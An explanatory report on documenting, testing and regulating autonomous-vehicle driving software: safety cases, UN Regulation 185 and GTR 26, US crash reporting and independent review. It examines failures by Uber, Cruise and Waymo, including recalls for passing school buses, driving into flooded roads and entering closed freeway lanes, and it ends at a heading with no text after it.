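Many developers write scenario files in OpenSCENARIO, a format from the vehicle-industry standards body ASAM. A file lists where each road user starts, what it does and what triggers each action. It can also set the height of the sun and the friction of the road. The road layout is in a separate file, which engineers also have to keep.

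A reviewer needs the file itself to see which trigger the engineers used, because the trigger can change the test without anyone noticing. Suppose the car starts 91 m from where the pedestrian will appear, and the file makes her step out after 5 s. At 13.4 m/s, the car is then 24 m away. If the next software release approaches at 12 m/s, the car is still 31 m away when she steps out, so the test is easier. Engineers can avoid this by making her step out when the car is 24 m away instead of after a set time.

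The simulator's version matters for a similar reason. Suppose release 8.3 passes in an updated simulator that lets the car brake at 8 m/s² instead of 7. Even the old software would stop 0.7 m short of the pedestrian in that simulator. Without both version numbers, a reviewer might attribute the pass to the repair when it came from the stronger simulated brakes.

If the pass criterion isn't recorded, a developer can later choose one that turns a failure into a pass. For example, a reference driver who reacts in 1 s would hit this pedestrian at about 5.6 m/s. By that standard, the tested car's collision was unavoidable, and its impact speed was lower than the driver's would have been.

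Developers also need to record failed runs. A car that fails half its runs has about a 97% chance of passing at least one of five, so a single stored pass is weak evidence if nobody knows how many attempts came before it. The FAA addresses this in its drone tests by requiring manufacturers to report every flight.

For a failed run, engineers should also keep the software's internal data. The list of detected objects would show whether the car detected the pedestrian late or detected her in time but braked late. Finding the cause is harder with end-to-end systems, whose neural network may produce no such list. Japan raised this issue with UN negotiators in October 2026, listing poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after accidents among its concerns, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises UN vehicle-regulation documents.

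Traceability means a reviewer can follow the links between a requirement, its tests, their failures and the repairs in either direction. If the developer replaces the front camera, for example, engineers can look up every test that used the old one and every safety claim that relied on those tests.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, describes a safety case report that contains evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the management system. The report must also contain a safety argument, which explains why this evidence is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

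A short safety case for pedestrians emerging from cover could look like this:

- **Main claim.** When a pedestrian emerges from cover, the car has an avoidable collision in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. "Avoidable" means that the reference driver would have avoided it.
- **Argument.** The claim is true if the test scenarios represent the encounters that the car will meet, the car passes them, and the simulator predicts what the real car would do.
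- **Evidence that the scenarios are representative.** Engineers drew the distances, walking speeds and lighting from traffic recordings, in the proportions in which they occur.
- **Evidence that the car passes.** In 3,000 randomly drawn scenarios, it had no avoidable collision. By the zero-failure formula, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.
- **Evidence that the simulator is accurate.** In ten stops on a dry track, the real and simulated stopping distances differed by less than 1 m.
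- **Counter-argument.** The sun was low and straight ahead in only 60 of the 3,000 scenarios, or 2%, and nobody has compared the simulator's glare with real glare. If the real car failed in one in ten such encounters, these failures alone would affect 0.2% of all encounters, twice the limit.

Engineers call a counter-argument like this a defeater. This one undermines the evidence about the simulator, so another 3,000 simulations would not answer it. The developer needs camera recordings made in real low sun, then track tests in the same conditions.

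In the meantime, the developer could make the car slow down. At 11 m/s, it would stop in about 18.5 m even if glare delayed its reaction to 0.9 s, which is less than the 22.9 m the reference driver needs from 13.4 m/s. If the developer adopts this speed limit, it becomes part of the argument, and the record should include evidence that the car obeys it.

Writing the counter-argument down lets a reviewer judge whether the answer to it is good enough. If the developer left it out, the 3,000 passes would look equally convincing for every kind of light. Safety cases often have this weakness because people who want a claim to be true tend to collect evidence for it. A University of York method for autonomous systems partly guards against this by defining the operating context and hazardous scenarios before developers assemble evidence that the system handles them.

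### UL 4600 and checking claims after release

The US standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles' safety cases, in 2020. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment of the result. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of tests, so a developer can follow it and still choose an acceptance limit that others consider too lenient.

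*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, are not enough for highly automated vehicles. It presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements to them. According to BSI, ISO 5083 gives guidance on design, testing and activities after release, but exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published. Many current robotaxi systems could therefore be exempt.

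A safety case can become false after release, because software, streets and other drivers change. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurements that show whether the claims in the case still hold. For the pedestrian claim, an SPI could be the share of encounters in which the car takes more than 0.6 s to react. Engineers can calculate the delay afterwards, starting from the first recorded image that shows the pedestrian.

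Suppose the safety case includes the claim that such delays happen in no more than one in 1,000 encounters. The fleet should then have no more than about 20 delays in 20,000 encounters. If it has 45, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer should re-examine the claim even if nobody has been hurt. Crash counts would take much longer to reveal the same problem.

An SPI is useful only if it is related to real danger. The European Commission tested several SPIs on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the results on GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.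 That is good enough to monitor a trend across a fleet but not to judge individual events, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would be false.

Waymo has published the structure of its safety case since 2023, though not all the evidence in it. The safety case's main claim is that there is no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into those from the system's architecture (such as a failed sensor), from driving behaviour (such as passing a van too fast) and from operating the service (such as a car stranded in a live lane). Its collision-avoidance tests, which compare its system with the NIEON reference driver, are evidence about driving behaviour. Outsiders can assess whether the structure makes sense, but they have to trust Waymo about most of the results.

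### Two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum voted for two sets of rules with largely the same content. They are separate because countries belong to different treaties and approve cars in different ways.

Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, but it doesn't bind carmakers by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must notify the forum in writing if it decides it can't. China told negotiators it was preparing more detailed national rules based on the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

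Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, mostly among countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, on about 30 January 2027. Until then it remains a draft. (UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which does not match the notice for Regulation 185.)

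Both regulations depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, says the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements. Its requirements are qualitative. For example, the system must not cause collisions and must reduce the severity of those it can't avoid.

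The detailed duties on scenarios and coverage appear in quotations from Regulation 185 in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Together with Sidley's summary and other accounts of the drafts, they describe these duties:

- **Scenario selection.** The manufacturer documents how it finds scenarios, using data, expert knowledge and random variation. The scenarios have to include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself. They must also include cases in which the car has to give up its trip and make itself safe.
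- **Coverage.** The manufacturer chooses a way to measure coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries, sets a target, and explains both. Assessors look at the combined results from simulation, tracks and roads. The manufacturer can measure coverage of the test conditions as well as of the behaviour that the car demonstrates.
- **Simulation.** The manufacturer has to show that its simulators are credible and state their limits.
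- **Audit.** The manufacturer runs a safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, with periodic internal and external audits. Authorities examine the safety case and may run tests of their own.
- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer monitors its vehicles, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authority. It then uses what it learns to update its list of hazards.

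For the pedestrian behind the van, an assessor could ask why the developer chose distances of 10 to 40 m, how many tests had low sun, and which of those the developer repeated on a track. The regulation requires "reasonable" coverage and has the manufacturer propose what that means, so it doesn't provide a correct answer to any of these questions.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes passages that include real-world testing as one of the three kinds of evidence. It therefore overstates the rule when it writes that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence." However, total mileage without a record of what the car encountered would be weak support for a claim about coverage.

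The regulations also list situations to consider. One annex covers animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In May 2026, negotiators postponed a proposal to count animals as road users, partly because some of them asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

The choice of confirmatory tests is especially important because a developer's own scenarios may all miss the same hazard. The European Commission explained in April 2026 that assessors can base these tests on the safety case and set them inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a proposal that the engineering association SAE made the same month. It would let assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence, request more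 tests, and vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges of existing ones. For example, an assessor could ask for the pedestrian test at 24 m if the developer had run it only at 28 m.

Assessors don't have all the instructions they need yet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 found that some duties in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching duty. A guidance document should help authorities interpret the rules consistently, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting it, over a month after the regulation could take effect. Negotiators also plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 on GlobalAutoRegs' timetable.

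The EU has had its own regulation on fully automated vehicles since 2022, so it does not have to wait for these rules. It already requires manufacturers to keep the simulation handbook described earlier and set up a safety management system. According to EUR-Lex, they must also send specified data from vehicles in use to the authority that approved the vehicles.

### What US developers have to document

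American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Those standards cover things like brakes and airbags but do not test how an automated driving system (ADS) drives. The two approaches compare as follows:

| | UN Regulation 185, once in force | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before sale | An authority assesses and approves the vehicle | The manufacturer certifies it |
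| Safety case | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Outside checks | Audits, review of the safety case and possible tests | Investigations of suspected defects, usually after release |
| Reports from service | Urgent notices, short-term reports and periodic reviews of trends | Reports of specified crashes |

Federal law requires US safety standards to be objective, so it is difficult to turn a safety case into a standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported the GTR but told NHTSA that a safety case would fit better in a separate rule on documentation. It also warned that too much formal documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations, but expects the text to influence American regulators and manufacturers.

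NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which developers can ignore without breaking a federal rule. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026, and the comment period is due to close a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety cases, testing methods and monitoring after release.

NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for the reporting for three years, with shorter reports focused on safety-critical information (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). When NHTSA issued the order in 2021, it let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the crash narrative and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Without these details, outsiders can't match a crash to the tests that should have predicted it.

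Consumer Reports (2026) wants the reports to also include any relevant system failure, whether the car tried to make itself safe, whether a remote worker helped and how many miles the ADS drove. Carmakers are more worried about reporting too much. The Alliance objects that the UN threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing because of a trivial sensor fault.

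Both sides have a point, because a threshold based on harm is a poor guide to what engineers can learn. They may learn little about the driving software from an injury that leads to a pharmacy visit. But if the car never detects a running pedestrian and misses her by 0.2 s, the event reveals a serious fault even though nobody is hurt. Developers could report such events in periodic summaries instead of filing an urgent notice for each. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft UN guidance from May 2026 would have manufacturers analyse every recorded occurrence but would not require a repair after each one.

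States add their own requirements. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. The Alliance notes that permits, safety-driver rules and liability vary from state to state. The public record of a car's testing may therefore be much more detailed in one state than in another.

### What the car itself records

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of data on speed, braking and seat belts around a crash. Engineers designed it for human drivers, so it can show that the car braked late but not whether the software had detected a pedestrian.

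The UN rules add a data storage system for automated driving. An older version, for the automated lane-keeping systems in UN Regulation 157, keeps a time-stamped list of events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre. This list helps investigators work out whether a person or the software was driving, but they need more information when the software was driving the whole time.

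According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from May 2026 would require the new recorder to keep camera images from 7 s before an event to 7 s after it. The UN working party adopted a revised version of the amendments that month. At 13.4 m/s, a car covers 94 m in 7 s, so the images would show its approach to the van, the position of the sun and the pedestrian stepping out. The images alone would not show when the software recognised her, or an incorrect instruction that a remote worker gave 30 s earlier.

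Sidley's summary adds that the recorder must resist tampering and that authorities must be able to retrieve its data electronically in standard formats. Manufacturers must also supply information for interpreting the data, because an investigator who finds, say, "object class 7" in a log needs to know whether that means a pedestrian or a traffic cone.

In September 2026, British delegates listed open questions about what the recorder and the manufacturer's reports should include after the car has stopped itself because of a fault or left its ODD, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This gap could matter in an investigation, because a car that stops in a dangerous place can be hit minutes later.

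Developers' own logs usually contain much more than the rules require, including sensor data and lists of detected objects. Engineers can use these logs to rebuild a crash as a simulated scenario and run it with the same software and map. If the simulated car brakes late, as the real one did, they can use the scenario to test fixes. If it stops in time, the reconstruction or the simulator may be missing whatever caused the crash.

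### Who checks the developer's work?

The company that wants to sell the car also writes its safety case, chooses most of its tests and keeps most of the evidence confidential. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless an independent party evaluates them. It wants NHTSA to evaluate them itself or require that outside experts check the system.

AAMVA (2026), the association of US state motor vehicle officials, also asks for third-party review. It proposes that developers publish summaries of their safety cases, with protection for confidential business information. A useful summary of the pedestrian case would include the claim, the acceptance limit, the number of tests and the unanswered counter-argument about glare, without revealing to competitors how the perception software works.

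The Alliance accepts that an independent view can strengthen a safety case but opposes government review before release. It says no country has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as those described in the GTR, and that the text includes no timetable or appeals process. It also wants companies to be allowed to use their own employees as reviewers, provided those employees are organisationally separate from the developers. It says outside reviewers could be scarce, would need access to trade secrets, and might share the blame if a car they approved proved unsafe.

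The concern about capacity is reasonable, since a regulator may have few people who can evaluate a driving system's neural networks. But that is a better reason to train and pay more reviewers than to go without them. Separate employees at the company know the system well and can catch honest mistakes, but their employer loses money if the release is late, so their approval is weaker evidence for the public than an outsider's.

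An independent auditor can check a developer's test records by rerunning a random sample instead of every test. If 5% of the records are wrong, an auditor who reruns 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that doesn't match. The auditor can do this on the developer's own computers, so the software stays confidential. But the auditor has to choose the sample, and each record must contain everything needed to repeat the run.

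Assessors can't discover that a scenario is missing by rerunning old tests, so they also need some tests that the developer hasn't seen. Even ten low-sun tests at random distances between 20 and 30 m would probably expose the late braking in the pedestrian example. Assessors should change these tests regularly, since a developer that knows the exact distances can tune its software to pass them.

Audits of a safety management system check whether the company has sound procedures and follows them. The Alliance points out that process rules do not set a minimum level of safe driving. A well-run company can still release a car that brakes late in low sun. The audit is more useful for finding out whether someone would notice the fault, record it and have the authority to stop the release.

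Responsibility is less clear when one company makes the driving system and another builds the car. GlobalAutoRegs reports that British officials have examined whether authorities could approve the driving system separately from the car under Regulation 185. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle model. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and a system tested with one car's brakes could need more distance to stop in another car.

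Outside review also depends on complete disclosure. In its early reports to NHTSA about a 2023 crash, for example, Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Such omissions would be easier to detect if an independent party held a copy of the recorder's data, and penalties for incomplete reports would discourage them.

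## What have failures on the road shown about the tests?

Most of the best-documented failures of driverless cars began with a condition that any developer would expect, such as a stopped school bus or a row of traffic cones. In several cases the car responded correctly at first and did something dangerous a few seconds later, so it would have passed a test that ended too early.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

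On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car on a test drive killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 s before the impact but kept reclassifying her, for example as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did so, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not work out in time that she was walking in front of the car. Uber's design also made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although people cross roads that way every day. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

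Checking single camera images would be a poor way to find this fault, because "bicycle" is a reasonable label for someone pushing one. Engineers would need to test the system on the whole crossing and check the predicted path at every step.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 ft (6 m). A collision test that stopped at the first impact would not include this manoeuvre.

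The car's cameras filmed the crash, but Cruise did not give regulators a full account of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports to NHTSA.

### Five recalls in a year

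Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that vehicles have a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them remotely, so they can stay in service during a recall.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stop for a school bus, then pass it while its stop arm was still out | New software, on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
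| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy is ready |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Enter a freeway construction zone at speed | New software, on all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep going | No freeway driving, until new software is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off after losing sight of an officer who had signalled them to stop | New software, on all cars by 6 November 2026 |

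The first three vehicle counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). They count the cars that had the defect, only a few of which are known to have malfunctioned.

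### How a prediction update affected school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and they must stay stopped. Waymo's cars usually did the first part. According to the recall filing, the second part went wrong like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.
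3. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to get out of the way, while children could still be crossing.

The rule about priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so the fault came from how that rule interacted with a new prediction method. Engineers who tested only the predictions could have found them more accurate on average and still missed how the planner would respond to them.

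A stopped school bus is foreseeable, and Waymo had already written rules for it. In its filing, Waymo does not describe how it tested the August release around school buses. It reports only "successful validation" of the later fix, without giving any scenarios or pass criteria.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the agency learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October. Waymo's filing gives the same date for the first known case of the fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise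 in such events.

Waymo installed the fix gradually between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

### The incidents after the fix

The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more school bus incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its cars' software. The district reported another on 1 December, according to a Reuters article in the AI Incident Database. Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

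Because the rollout took 12 days, a car that passed a bus on 10 November might have had either version of the software. Investigators need to know the version in each incident to tell whether the fix failed or had not yet reached that car. NHTSA requested this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with video, the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and any exchange with remote staff. It also requested every relevant test and simulation, with the criteria Waymo had used to judge them. The incident on 1 December came after the rollout, so old software is unlikely to explain it.

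The best-documented case after the fix has a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account of what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The weather was clear and dry.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
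3. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth human driver passed the bus.
6. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A fifth human driver followed.

The November fix might have worked as designed here. It stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus, whereas this car moved after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. However, the children faced the same danger, so a safety case has to cover remote agents as well as software. NHTSA defines the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle".

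On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

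The fix may have reduced the incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the query came almost a year after the fix, a period with about nine months of school. If the fix had changed nothing, about 9/11 of the incidents, or 82%, would have come after it. If the real share was 60%, the monthly rate fell by about two-thirds. Waymo drove far more miles each week in 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. People may also have reported incidents more often once they knew about the problem.

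Waymo's reply is encouraging but limited evidence. A citation requires police or a school district to notice a violation and pursue it, and the first known case did not lead to one. Schools were also closed for part of the period. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. In 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would give the total needed to calculate that share.

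Waymo's comparison with human drivers sets a low standard here. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin, which a careful and competent driver would not have done.

### What a regression test would have to cover

After changing software, engineers run regression tests to check that a repaired fault has not returned and that the change has not broken anything else. For the school-bus fix, the known incidents and NHTSA's questions suggest varying at least five things:

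| What to vary | Values | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the stop | Arm starting to extend; children boarding or leaving; boarding finished but arm still out; arm out with nobody in sight | NHTSA's investigation covers all these stages |
| Direction of approach | From behind; oncoming; from a side street | The Atlanta car came from a side street, and the Austin car was oncoming |
| Reason to move | None; a car waiting behind; other cars passing the bus; a priority vehicle that seems blocked | The last of these set off the original fault |
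| Remote agent's answer | Not needed; correct; wrong; late | The Austin car acted on a wrong answer |
| Light | Daylight; low sun; darkness | Winter school runs can happen in all three |

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 576 combinations. At two minutes each, one simulator could run them all in about 19 hours, so there is little reason to use pairwise testing. A pairwise set could omit the combination that occurred in Austin, where an oncoming car detected other vehicles passing the bus and then received a wrong answer.

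Each run has to continue until the bus retracts its arm and turns off its lights, and the car passes only if it stays stopped until then. The August release could pass a test that ended when the car first stopped.

Engineers also have to repeat each run, because small differences in timing can change a prediction. If a fault appears in one in 50 runs of a scenario, they need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Running every combination 150 times would take 2,880 hours, or a little over a day on 100 simulators.

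Engineers should also run the faulty August release through the same tests. If it passes them all, the tests do not reproduce the original problem, so passing them is weak evidence that the fix works.

Other tests have to check for overcorrection. A car that never moves near a school bus would pass all 576 tests, but it would block the road behind every parked bus. The car still has to drive past a bus whose signals are off and make room for an ambulance. Engineers must also decide what the car should do if an ambulance comes up behind it while the bus's stop arm is out, because the rule to stop for the bus conflicts with the rule to make way for the ambulance.

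A remote agent's wrong answer also raises the question of whether the car should rely on one agent. An agent who wrongly says that the signals are active makes the car wait unnecessarily for a minute or two, but one who wrongly says they are inactive may send it into a child's path. One remedy would be to require a second agent to agree before the car passes anything it has identified as a possible school bus. However, two agents looking at the same poor image might easily make the same mistake, just as heavy rain can affect a camera and a lidar together.

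Finally, Waymo would need to run these tests on every later release. The original fault came from a change to the prediction software, so repeating the school-bus tests only after editing the school-bus rules would have missed it.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

Remote assistance was also central to Waymo's problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the events to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

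Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and, in some cases, to ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. The cars had no notable problems from noon, when the first lights failed, until about 5 p.m. Then requests for confirmation rose well above normal, the agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

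If 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 requests are waiting. The next car to send a request then waits 7.5 minutes, even though every car and agent is working normally.

A test of one car at one dark intersection cannot reveal this. Engineers would need to simulate hundreds of cars that share a limited number of agents, then increase the number of dark traffic lights until waiting times became unacceptable. Waymo called the outage "a novel challenge" but did not describe any earlier test of this kind.

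The commission's definition of a stoppage let investigators ask for a count. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not continue without outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It initially claimed that the data were confidential, then chose to publish them.

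The effect on emergency services is less clear. Waymo knew of two cars that had been moved by hand by first responders, and said it could not speculate about the responders' wider experience. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Regression tests should check that these changes reduce the backlog of requests without making cars enter intersections too readily. The tests should also include poor mobile reception, since a power cut can affect phone networks.

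### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

Floods are foreseeable there, and the car's sensors had picked up the danger. The car would therefore have passed a perception test, as well as a driving test that required it only to slow down. A better test would require the car to stop before any water it cannot safely cross.

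That criterion is hard to meet because a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look alike, and stopping suddenly for a puddle on a fast road could cause a rear-end crash. Engineers could test the car with pairs of scenes that differ mainly in depth, including some where the only clue to depth is a half-submerged kerb or signpost. In its filing, Waymo does not give a cause for the decision to continue or mention earlier flood tests.

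The interim remedy did not change this decision. Instead, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by changing its maps and keeping cars away from fast roads when flooding was more likely. NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

Tests of the interim remedy should measure how quickly it works. If a road floods 20 minutes after heavy rain begins, but Waymo needs 10 minutes to identify the risk and another 15 to clear its cars from the area, some cars could still reach the floodwater, and their driving software would be no better prepared for it than before the remedy.

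### Closed freeway lanes and the California ban

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026. Six of these were in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

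Waymo said that in the May entries the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. To find the second fault, engineers need a scenario that combines a closed lane with a reason to leave the open one, such as a slow truck or an object on the road. The gap between two cones on a freeway is much longer than a car, so the closed lane can look like free space. A test with cones and no other hazard would not make the car choose between avoiding a hazard and staying out of the closed lane.

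The incidents came in clusters, as one would expect from cars that share software. Five cars made the mistake in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven in the Bay Area on 18 May.

The June software remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Rivers reports that the November filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury.

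If that list is complete, the cars drove for 14 weeks after the remedy without a known incident, then had 11 in less than six weeks. After the first 14 weeks, a developer could reasonably have thought the problem was solved. The change might have come from new software, different construction sites or more freeway driving, but Waymo has publicly cited only "unusual circumstances".

The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police who were running a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. In a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first one confused him, but he stayed behind the patrol car because its movements made the intention obvious. Police routinely use traffic breaks on California freeways, so a developer operating there should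 expect them.

The June remedy had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a road without cones or closure signs, so the improvement may not have applied. A regression test built only from the 13 earlier incidents would not have included this situation.

California's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country on 18 November and filed the new recall a day later. It still had no software fix on 30 November, according to Rivers.

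### People hidden from view

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a shorter, consistent account.

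Traffic passing in front of an officer is foreseeable, since the officer is there to direct it. The car had recognised the signal, so it would have passed a test in which the officer was always in view. No public account describes what Waymo tested before the crash.

A suitable scenario is easy to write. A 20 m truck crosses at 5 m/s and hides the officer for about 4 s, and the car passes the test if it stays still until the officer waves it on. Testers can then hide the officer for longer, add a second truck or have another officer take over. They also need a case in which the officer leaves for good, to check that the car doesn't wait forever.

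Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation Into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision With Student*. The crash closely resembles the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

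NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, and how it behaved after the impact. HeadTopics reports that the car was traveling at about 17 mph (7.6 m/s) in a 25 mph zone. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 7.9 m to stop from that speed but only 3.7 m from 10 mph. A test of whether the car is cautious enough therefore has to let it choose its own speed as it approaches the school.

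### How the crash record can still be good

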